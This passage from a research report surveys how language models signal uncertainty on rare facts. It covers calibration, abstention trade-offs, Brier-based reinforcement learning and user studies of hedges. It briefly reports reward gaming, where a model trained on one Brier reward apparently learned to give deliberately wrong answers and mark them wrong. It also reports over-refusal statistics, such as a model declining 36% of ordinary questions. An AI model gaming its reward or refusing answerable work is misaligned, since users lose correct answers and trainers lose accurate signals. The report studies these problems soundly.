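It made sense for participants to follow the AI's wrong answers, given their mistaken belief that the answers were probably right. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following good advice is sensible, but argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants knew only that an AI had given an answer, and in their experience such answers may usually have been right. With an average confidence of 74% and equal amounts to win and lose, they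 could expect to gain nearly five cents by answering.

Following can be sensible even for someone who knows exactly how bad a model is at rare questions. Suppose a user would get 30% of them right alone and the model gets 45% right. The user gains 15 right answers per 100 by always following the model, and is still wrong more often than right. Shaw and Nave's results lead to a similar conclusion by another route. If a right assistant adds 25 points to accuracy and a wrong one takes away 15, having the assistant helps on average whenever it is right more than about 38% of the time. (Those effects come from reasoning problems and could be different for rare facts.)

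Whether to follow an answer, decline it or check it depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort checking takes. The table assumes that a right answer is worth 1 point and that checking always finds it. It shows the average result of each choice and the most effort a user should be willing to put into checking.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Follow the model | Guess alone | Decline | Check if it costs less than |
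|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.45 | +0.30 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | +0.18 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.80 | 0 | 1.00 |

Following the model beats guessing in every row, but declining beats both once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.8 points. In the pub quiz, a wrong answer carries no penalty and the rules forbid looking things up, so the best policy is to write down the model's answer about *To Serve and Protect*. A shopkeeper who asks about a local by-law and risks a fine should look it up or ask the council, and if neither is possible, should avoid acting on the model's answer.

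Sometimes the user can't decline to choose. A parent with a sick child, for example, has to give some dose of a medicine or none, and either could be wrong. Checking the answer is then worth up to 0.55 × (1 + the points lost for a wrong answer). If a mistake loses 9 points, checking is worth up to 5.5 points, more than five times the 1 point a right answer is worth.

A user can also get more answers right by following the model only on questions they can't answer themselves. Suppose the user's 30 right answers per 100 consist of 20 they know and 10 lucky guesses among the other 80. If the model is equally accurate on both groups, a user who keeps the 20 and follows the model on the rest would get about 56 right, compared with 45 from always following it. The film experiments suggest that people find this hard, since participants with the assistant gave up many of their own right answers.

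All of this assumes that the user knows the model's accuracy on rare questions. Suppose they use its overall accuracy of about 94% instead. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, they will expect to gain 0.76 points by following the model and will check only if the deduction for checking is less than 0.24 points. At the model's real accuracy of 45% on rare questions, following it loses 1.2 points on average, and checking is worthwhile at up to four times that deduction.

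## Can a model tell when it does not know?

Users can't see how likely a model is to be right about a rare subject, but the model's calculations may contain some of that information. If the model learned the name KVOS-TV firmly in training, a question about *To Serve and Protect* should produce different internal activity from a question about a series it never encountered. Researchers have found several useful signals of this kind, but none reliably identifies wrong answers.

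### How to measure a model's confidence

The signal that takes the least computation is *word probabilities*. A low probability for "KVOS" suggests that other names were also likely. Reading these probabilities takes almost no computation, but many companies hide them from their customers. The probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing, since a model may split probability between "KVOS-TV" and "a station called KVOS" without any uncertainty about the station.

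*Agreement among repeated answers* avoids both problems. Researchers ask the same question several times and check whether the answers match. This works with any chatbot, but ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) examines how uncertainty varies from word to word within a single answer. Its score requires access to the word probabilities, but it did about as well as methods that need many answers.

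A model can also *state its confidence* as a number or with a hedge such as "I believe it was". Hedges are harder to study because someone has to decide how much doubt each one expresses. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues paid people to rate 10,000 hedges from 0 to 100, and used some of the ratings to train a small program that converts hedges into numbers.

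Finally, researchers can train a *classifier on internal activity*, often called a probe. They record the numbers inside a model while it answers many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and train a simple program to predict the label from those numbers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some probes instead predict how much repeated answers would disagree, which avoids having to generate those answers. Building a probe requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't build one for most commercial chatbots.

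### Semantic entropy, step by step

The best-known measure of agreement is *semantic entropy*, which compares what answers mean instead of how they are worded. Suppose a model answers the question about *To Serve and Protect* ten times. A second model groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other, so "KVOS-TV" and "It was KVOS" count as one meaning. If five answers name KVOS-TV, three name a Seattle station and two name a station in Spokane, the groups hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the answers. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula, in which *p* is each group's share:

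$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

For these three groups, the result is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or about 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The maximum is 2.30, when all ten answers differ in meaning, and the minimum is 0, when all ten have the same meaning.

Low entropy shows only that a model is consistent, though *HalluScan* treats it as a sign that an answer is factually grounded. A false answer repeated ten times also has an entropy of 0. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, answered questions from the reading test SQuAD ten times each. For about 12% of its false answers, all ten were identical. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain.

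Rephrasing a question can expose some errors that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that recur in every phrasing from those that become right under an equivalent phrasing, which show that the model had access to the fact. It calls the recurring errors "confabulations", which is confusing because research on semantic entropy uses that word for errors that vary.

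### How well the signals work on rare facts

Tao and colleagues compared several signals on SimpleQA and on 1,000 questions from PopQA. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and GPT-5-mini answers only about a fifth of them correctly. PopQA includes many questions about little-known subjects. The table shows each signal's AUROC for GPT-5-mini and for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Declining to answer counts as zero confidence.

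| Signal | GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini, PopQA | gpt-oss-120b, SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Stated number | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Word probabilities | not tested | not tested | 0.71 | 0.81 |

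The best signal was not the same in every column, but it always scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Ordinary wording, which is all most users see, was usually the worst signal. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b's wording separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Repeated answers from the same model separated them fairly well, so the model produced information about its reliability that did not reach the reader.

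The stated confidence levels were also far too high or too low to take at face value. Researchers measure this with *expected calibration error*, which is calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence, comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy, and averaging the gaps. For gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, the average gap was 56 percentage points. A user could still have used the model's stated confidence to rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct, with moderate success.

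### What it costs to decline

Yona and colleagues argue that an AUROC of 0.8 is too low to eliminate errors without unacceptable drawbacks. They think models have become more accurate mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing their correct answers from their errors. They conjecture that models may lack the information to do this well. The AUROC values they collected from the literature mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, a task that resembles recalling rare facts.

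A simulation of 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, shows what an AUROC of 0.71 means in practice. Right answers had higher confidence on average, but their scores overlapped heavily with those of wrong answers. The scores were adjusted until calibration was nearly perfect. The simulated model then declined every question below a confidence threshold, which was raised until only 5% of all questions received a wrong answer. At that threshold, the model also declined 52% of the questions it would have answered correctly. This loss would be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

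The table converts these results into answers per 100 questions:

| | Answers everything | Declines, AUROC 0.71 | Declines, AUROC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75 | 36 | 54 |
| Wrong | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 59 | 41 |
| Wrong among answers given | 25% | 12% | 8% |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, so even the cautious model is wrong in 12% of the answers it gives. Rare facts raise this error rate. Suppose a model would get 45 of 100 rare questions right, and the same confidence threshold keeps 48% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It would then give about 22 right answers and 11 wrong ones. It would decline two-thirds of the questions, and a third of its answers would still be wrong.

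The simulation shows the consequences of an AUROC of 0.71, but it doesn't show that models can't do better. Yona and colleagues support that conjecture with several other findings. Probes trained to detect truth on one kind of question often fail on another. Training models to confess deliberate rule-breaking did not teach them to confess factual errors. Longer reasoning often increases hallucination, even though it helps with many other tasks. These findings fit the conjecture, but weak methods or poor incentives could also explain them.

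### Evidence from 2026 models

The best evidence against a low ceiling comes from Gemini 4 Carbon, which got 59% of the questions on AA-Omniscience v1.1 right and 5% wrong. Nobody has published how many it would get right if it had to answer every question, but 68% is a reasonable guess because that was the best accuracy of any model on the test. If so, declining cut its errors from 32% to 5% and discarded only 13% of its right answers. If it would have got 75% right, the simulation's starting accuracy, it discarded 21%, which is still much less than 52% and less than the 28% expected at an AUROC of 0.85.

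This result doesn't refute the conjecture for rare facts. A model can more easily tell what it knows when a test mixes questions it knows well with questions it has no idea about, and Gemini 4 Carbon might do much worse among questions of similar rarity. It might also know more than 75% of the answers, in which case it withheld more right answers than it seems. But the result suggests that many other models answer wrongly because their developers have not made them cautious, and not because caution would make them lose most of their right answers.

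*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) reports a less favourable trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and losing right ones. Şenol had eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, list the information a question required, rate their confidence in each item and answer only if the average was at least 0.9. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of questions to 8.9%, but right answers fell from 86.9% to about 78.6%. The models would have been right on 69% of the questions they declined to answer.

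When five of the models answered 300 ordinary factual questions, the same method reduced wrong answers from 41.2% to 27.4% and right answers only from 58.8% to about 55.6%. The method let through about two-thirds of the wrong answers on both tests, so the main reason for the better trade-off here is probably that there were more errors to remove. Where a model is often wrong, as it is on rare facts, declining to answer therefore loses relatively few right answers for each error it prevents, although many of the remaining answers will still be wrong.

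Şenol's figures need some caution because, without the method, Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, scored 89.1% on TruthfulQA, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. Similar results from such different models suggest that something besides knowledge was limiting the scores.

A model that declines at the right moments may also be reacting to how a question is worded. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixed ordinary questions with invented ones that had no supported answer, such as questions about made-up people and events. Qwen3-8B declined every invented question, but it also declined 36% of the ordinary ones. The newer Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the invented questions and only 6% of the ordinary ones. A simple program that looked only at letter and word patterns in the questions told the two kinds apart with an AUROC of 0.98. The models may have used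 the same patterns, so the newer model's results may not show better self-knowledge.

The same problem affects any test that mixes common and rare subjects. In the earlier example of a user with 2,000 questions, rarity alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. A model that hedged whenever a name looked obscure could therefore score within the range Yona and colleagues report, even if it could not distinguish its right answers about rare subjects from its wrong ones.

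### Matching the wording to the model's uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that models should answer uncertain questions and say how uncertain they are, instead of declining. They call this *faithful uncertainty*. A model's wording should match its internal uncertainty, which they measure by how often its other answers to the same question contradict the one it gave:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting answers}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

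If four of ten repeated answers contradict "KVOS-TV", the model's confidence in that answer is 0.6. Another language model then estimates, from the wording alone, how likely a reader would think the answer is to be correct. That estimate might be 0.95 for "The series debuted on KVOS-TV" and 0.65 for "It was probably KVOS-TV, but I'm not certain". Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between the estimate and the model's confidence, so the plain statement scores 0.65 and the hedged one 0.95. When researchers average these scores with equal weight for each level of confidence, 0.5 means that wording is unrelated to confidence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

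Getting a model to report its uncertainty is easier than eliminating its errors, because the model doesn't have to determine whether its answer is true. Reporting uncertainty also preserves correct answers that a cautious model would withhold, and lets users decide how much certainty they need.

A false answer that the model gives every time is still worded confidently and gets a perfect score for faithfulness. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge can fix them. Such mistakes could be common, since a fifth of the wrong answers in the simulation had higher confidence than half of the right ones. The proposal also reduces hallucinations partly by redefining them, because a hedged falsehood no longer counts as one. The number of false statements stays the same, and the benefit depends on how readers respond to the hedges.

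Yona and colleagues discuss some objections themselves, including the concern that work on uncertainty could distract developers from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that the two efforts complement each other and that developers already have strong reasons to add knowledge. Recent results support their reply, since Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than its predecessor but also more wrong ones.

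Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may see hedging as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that they don't propose hedging in creative work, and that a model writing a long text could flag a single date or line of code as uncertain. That would make hedges less annoying, but developers would still face commercial pressure to make models sound sure, because they train on human ratings and raters tend to mark down hedged answers.

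The most serious challenge is that models may already represent whether a statement is true, and researchers may only need better probes to find that representation. If so, the AUROC values of the last few years reflect immature methods. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a representation covers every rare fact, but they acknowledge that finding one would ease the trade-off. Studies of models' internals give some support to both views.

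### What happens inside the model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answers a question. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The model declines by default, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains. Features that lead to "I don't have enough information" are active for any question, and a feature for familiar names switches them off. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates this familiarity feature, so the model answers, but it declines when given the unknown name Michael Batkin, which doesn't activate the feature. When the researchers activated the feature artificially, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

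The same thing can happen without any interference if the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The familiarity feature may still switch off the default, and the model then invents a plausible answer. This is a particular danger with rare facts, because a model can recognise a subject without knowing the fact in question. For example, a model that knows nothing about the series *To Serve and Protect* might find the title familiar from the police motto. This is speculation, since nobody has traced how a model handles this question. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and takes hours of human work for each one.

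Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision, whether to answer or abstain, in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model produced its first word, they compared the score of the most likely first word of an answer with that of the most likely first word of a reply such as "I don't know". The higher score predicted which kind of reply the model gave 97.6% of the time.

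Some of the questions had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. The difference between the two scores separated these from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues strengthened and weakened individual components of each model. A small share of the components, typically about 5%, had most of the influence on whether the model answered. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that promoted declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the late components up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from about 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that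 they declined from 32% to about 42%.

This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that declining is the default, because the studies examined different models and asked different questions. Anthropic identified what switches declining off, while Nguyen and colleagues measured when each influence acts. In both accounts, a model can answer even though part of its internal activity favours declining.

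A classifier that reads the influential components directly chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own decisions, and cut unnecessary refusals from 32% to 13%. It also improved decisions on two sets of questions it hadn't been trained on. Semantic entropy was barely better than chance at this task, with an average AUROC of 0.53, probably because a model can repeatedly give the same answer to an unanswerable question.

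These results support the view that models contain information they don't use, at least about whether a question can be answered. They provide much less evidence about rare facts, because Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about the television station. A model could recognise that such a question has an answer and still have no sign that its own answer is wrong.

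It is also uncertain how well a model can report on its internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers planted concepts in models' internal activity and asked the models whether they noticed anything. Some models could identify the concept, but only in certain circumstances. A model that hedges may therefore be reporting a real internal signal, or may only have learned which kinds of questions people usually hedge about.

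### Training a model to state its chances

Developers could teach models to express uncertainty by training them on example answers with suitable hedges, but Yona and colleagues point out that such examples go out of date. If the example answer is "I don't know" but the model has since learned the fact, the example teaches the model to express doubt it doesn't have. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores the model's current answers.

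In Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with each answer. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a measure that statisticians have long used to judge weather forecasts and other predictions. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.64. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best average result by stating the true probability. The table shows the average reward for a model that has a 45% or a 90% chance of being right:

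| True chance of being right | States 10% | States 45% | States 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

In both rows, the model receives the highest reward by stating its confidence accurately. The usual reward counts only right answers, so the model would receive 0.45 or 0.90 on average whatever confidence it stated.

Damani and colleagues prove that their reward gives a model no incentive to give deliberately false answers with zero confidence, even though that confidence would be perfectly accurate. A model that has a chance *p* of being right and states it accurately scores *p*² on average, which is more than the zero it would get for a deliberate error. Some other proper scoring rules do create this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 45% chance of being right would score −0.24 on average, which is less than the zero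 for a deliberate error.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model would often be uncertain. Their method left accuracy almost unchanged from ordinary training, at 62%, but reduced expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. On six other tests, it reduced average calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21 and raised average AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68. Two of those tests, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, include obscure facts, but the averages also cover mathematics, science and common sense, so they don't show how well the method works on rare facts.

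The training improved calibration much more than discrimination. The trained model's AUROC of 0.68 is slightly below the range Yona and colleagues consider too low, so it would still have to discard many right answers to avoid most errors. However, it generalised better than a probe, which scored 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 on the other tests. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier-based reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

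The balance between the two parts of the reward matters a lot. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several versions on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Under a reward labelled "Brier Score", the model had 0% accuracy and almost perfect calibration on moderately difficult questions. It had apparently learned to give wrong answers and say that they were wrong. A version called "Brier-1", which seems to match the reward of Damani and colleagues, produced 63% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.64.

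"Brier-2" had a better AUROC, 0.77, but only 53% accuracy. On hard questions its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.67 for Brier-1, while its accuracy was 23%, compared with 42%. If the name means that the Brier penalty counts double, an honest answer scores lower than a deliberate error whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. That would explain the results, because the model would learn to discard its less certain answers, making the remaining right answers easier to recognise. On rare facts, where many right answers are uncertain, the model would lose many right answers in exchange for better discrimination.

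## Does telling users that the model is unsure improve their decisions?

A language model can signal uncertainty about an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", or the interface can add a confidence percentage, highlight doubtful words or explain what might be wrong. To be useful, any of these signals must reduce people's reliance on wrong answers more than their reliance on right ones.

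A signal that only makes people more suspicious fails this test. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, half are wrong, and users can't tell which. They follow 80% of the unhedged answers and 40% of the hedged ones, gaining a point for each right answer they follow and losing a point for each wrong one.

| Where the hedges appear | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|
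| Nowhere | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0 |
| On every answer | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0 |
| On 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones | 34 of 50 | 26 of 50 | +8 |
| On every wrong answer and no right ones | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | +20 |

Hedging every answer halves the number of wrong answers people follow, but it also halves the number of right answers they follow, so they gain nothing overall. If following a wrong answer lost them 3 points instead of 1, hedging every answer would reduce their loss from 80 points to 40. But they would lose nothing if they ignored the model, and they could be told to do that in a single general warning.

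*Selective reliance* is the share of right answers that people follow minus the share of wrong ones. If people have no other clues, it is the product of two differences:

$$\text{selective reliance} = (r_{\text{plain}} - r_{\text{hedged}}) \times (h_{\text{wrong}} - h_{\text{right}})$$

The first bracket is how much a hedge lowers reliance, and the second is how much more often hedges fall on wrong answers than on right ones. In the table's third row, their product is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percentage points. The hedges in that row have an AUROC of 0.70; some real models' signals score higher and others lower. A signal fails if people ignore it, or if they follow it but it appears no more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

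### Hedges in words

Much of the later work builds on *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which compared confident replies with hedged ones. Hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to accept its answers, but later papers disagree about whether decisions improved. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) reports that first-person hedges reduced overreliance and improved people's judgements, while *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that accuracy did not improve. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. This finding fits better with Do and Geyer's, because people who reject more wrong answers should usually make better decisions.

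Small changes in wording clearly affect how much people rely on a model. Zhou and colleagues had 25 participants play a trivia game with an AI agent. Only 4% relied on the phrase "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". Each participant accounts for four percentage points, so the order of "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" means little. The game measures how strongly people respond to a hedge, but it can't show whether they respond selectively, because participants saw no answers.

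Poelitz and colleagues used a puzzle to test selectivity directly. One player sees a target pattern and describes a piece, such as a pink spiral. GPT-4.1 then picks one of 24 similar pieces and places it. The researchers showed 210 people in Britain recordings of these games from the first player's point of view and asked whether they would accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

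Each participant saw one of five versions. The first showed the AI's ordinary message, and the second added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. The third and fourth added hedges to that description. In the third, the researchers used the true answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the fourth, hedges appeared when the model's stated probabilities were spread over many pieces. The fifth showed the ordinary message and let participants see the board.

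| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Selective reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Description, with hedges placed by the researchers | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Description, with hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Ordinary message and the board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

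(The last column comes from unrounded figures.)

Well-placed hedges helped people about as much as seeing the board did. They lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points more than the description did, though the difference was only just statistically significant, and they hardly changed acceptance of right moves. People seem to have made worse decisions with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty than with the description alone, although that difference could be due to chance.

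Those hedges failed because they carried almost no information. About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. People still took the hedges seriously, and when the model hedged on a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

The large benefit of a precise description probably wouldn't carry over to rare facts. Participants knew which piece the first player wanted, so they could check the description against it. Someone who asks which station first showed *To Serve and Protect* has nothing to check a more detailed answer against.

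### Labels and percentages

A label on the whole answer is easier to build than a well-phrased hedge. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several designs on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

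Some screenshots showed "high confidence" or "low confidence", some showed 85% or 30%, and others stated the confidence level in a sentence. The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. Participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average when the signal was high and 3.62 when it was low. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence signal affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right.

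The labels raised or lowered ratings by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. If the labels had always been correct, right answers would have scored about 0.3 points higher than wrong ones on a five-point scale. That is twice the actual difference, but still small. The experiment measured opinions after people saw a single screenshot, so it doesn't show how many would have taken the wrong dose.

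Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, although trust fell further after a wrong answer with a high-confidence signal. This agrees with Rechkemmer and Yin's *When confidence meets accuracy* (2022), which Poelitz and colleagues cite as finding that stated confidence affects people's beliefs, but the accuracy they observe has a stronger effect on what they accept. Users rarely observe a model's accuracy on rare subjects, so they may have only the indicator to go on.

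### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A long answer can mix right and wrong statements, so a single label for the whole answer may be too crude. Do and Geyer studied such answers using ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Their 148 participants, all IBM employees, were almost completely unfamiliar with the people described. Each participant read four biographies and judged whether one statement in each was correct, and could follow a link to the person's Wikipedia page to check.

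Human fact-checkers had already marked every fact as right or wrong. One group saw the wrong facts highlighted in orange, and another saw the right facts highlighted in blue. A third group saw a small mark where each wrong fact had been deleted. A fourth saw the wrong facts made vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s". The last group saw the original biography.

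| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Opened the Wikipedia link |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 66% | 37% |
| Right facts highlighted | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong facts deleted | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 90% | 56% |

People did worst when the interface highlighted every error in orange, even though they could have judged each statement by its colour. The difference from the original biography could be chance, but highlighting errors did significantly worse than deleting them or making them vague. Some participants may have misunderstood the orange, or doubted that a system would mark its own mistakes and still display them. Do and Geyer cite earlier participants who wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes".

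The advantage of deletion is less impressive than it looks, because it removed the false claim participants would otherwise have had to resist, and because it relied on perfect fact-checking. A real detector would delete some true claims and leave some false ones, with nothing in the biography to show readers which.

Villavicencio and colleagues used a real model's uncertainty. They gave 192 Americans with degrees, but no medical jobs, eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before choosing an answer. One group saw no uncertainty, while the others saw it in one of three forms:

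- A bar showed the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer.
- A diagram showed its uncertainty about each step of the reasoning, with arguments for and against the main claim.
- Red shading marked individual words to which the model had given low probability.

| Form of signal | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Selective reliance | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
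| None | 83% | 52% | 31 points | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22 points | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 30 points | 65% |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% | 31 points | 65% |

None of the signals improved selective reliance or accuracy. Marking individual words significantly raised agreement with the AI, from 67% to 73% overall, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. One possible reason is that a few red words make the rest of a paragraph look reliable. A word can also have a low probability because there were other ways to phrase the same point, so the marks may have drawn attention to words that weren't errors.

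Participants checked less often when a diagram marked the reasoning steps. They clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for participants who saw no signal. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. The group with the diagram was also less confident in its final answers than the group without a signal.

But searching less may not have done much harm. People with the diagram searched on only 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong, and the second figure matches the overall rate for the group without a signal. They seem to have skipped mainly searches they didn't need. The three groups also saw very different displays, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences.

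### Explaining what is doubtful

People might make better use of an uncertainty signal if it came with an explanation of what could be wrong. The reasoning diagram in the medical experiment was one form of explanation, and it did not change accuracy.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate system for long answers. It lists the most doubtful claims in order of priority, explains how each might be wrong and suggests how to check it. For instance, it might warn that a biography could have confused two locations and recommend a web search. Eighteen regular users of language models tried this system and a simpler one that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both systems used signals from Qwen3-8B, the model that had written the answers. Participants could make five checks on each answer before passing it to an imagined teammate.

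People were much better at choosing which statements to check with U-Lens than with sentence labels, but not clearly better at deciding whether those statements were true. With U-Lens, they used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with sentence labels. They also finished in an average of 22 minutes instead of 29. They correctly judged 72.5% of the statements they checked, compared with 62.5% with sentence labels, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in such a small group.

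Everyone in this experiment saw some signal, so the results don't show whether either system was better than no signal. Six of the 18 participants worried that the list broke up their reading or drew their attention away from the rest of the content. One said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully".

Older research on explaining a model's answers, rather than its doubts, was also disappointing. Poelitz and colleagues summarise one experiment, from *Appropriate reliance on AI advice* by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in which explanations led people to accept more right recommendations but not to reject more wrong ones.

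An explanation can also mislead users about the model itself. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes whether people find an explanation understandable, whether it helps them reach their goal, and whether it reflects the model's actual computation. An explanation can be clear and persuasive without reflecting the computation, which may make users overconfident. If a model's explanation says it is unsure only about the date a series began, a reader may stop worrying about the station.

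### Real uncertainty and rare subjects

Most of these experiments differ from ordinary use in at least one important way. Only Villavicencio and colleagues, Mei and colleagues, and one version of Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle used a real model's uncertainty. Warren and colleagues assigned the confidence themselves, Zhou and colleagues chose Marvin's phrases, and Do and Geyer used human fact-checking.

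None of the experiments combined a real model's uncertainty about rare facts with a comparison group that saw no uncertainty signal. The biographies used by Do and Geyer come closest to testing rare facts. Mei and colleagues chose subjects that people recognised but knew little about. Villavicencio and colleagues asked medical questions that were hard for the participants, but nobody measured how rare they were in training text. The puzzle involved no stored facts, and Warren and colleagues asked about everyday topics.

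The models were also fairly weak by current standards. If newer models can place hedges more accurately, people would make better decisions even if they responded to hedges in the same way. The results for hedges placed by the researchers therefore help estimate how much a good signal could improve decisions, while the results for real signals show the effect of some existing ones.

### Why signals fail

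People and models may use the same words for different amounts of doubt. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled human ratings of 115 phrases from earlier research, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, people placed "toss-up" at 0.50 and "definite" at 0.99. They then asked models to hedge their answers and used the human ratings to convert each hedge into a number.

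These numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where its hedges did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to models and people using the same words differently. For example, models often attach far less uncertainty to "possible" than people do, so a reader may reject an answer marked "possible" even though such answers are usually right.

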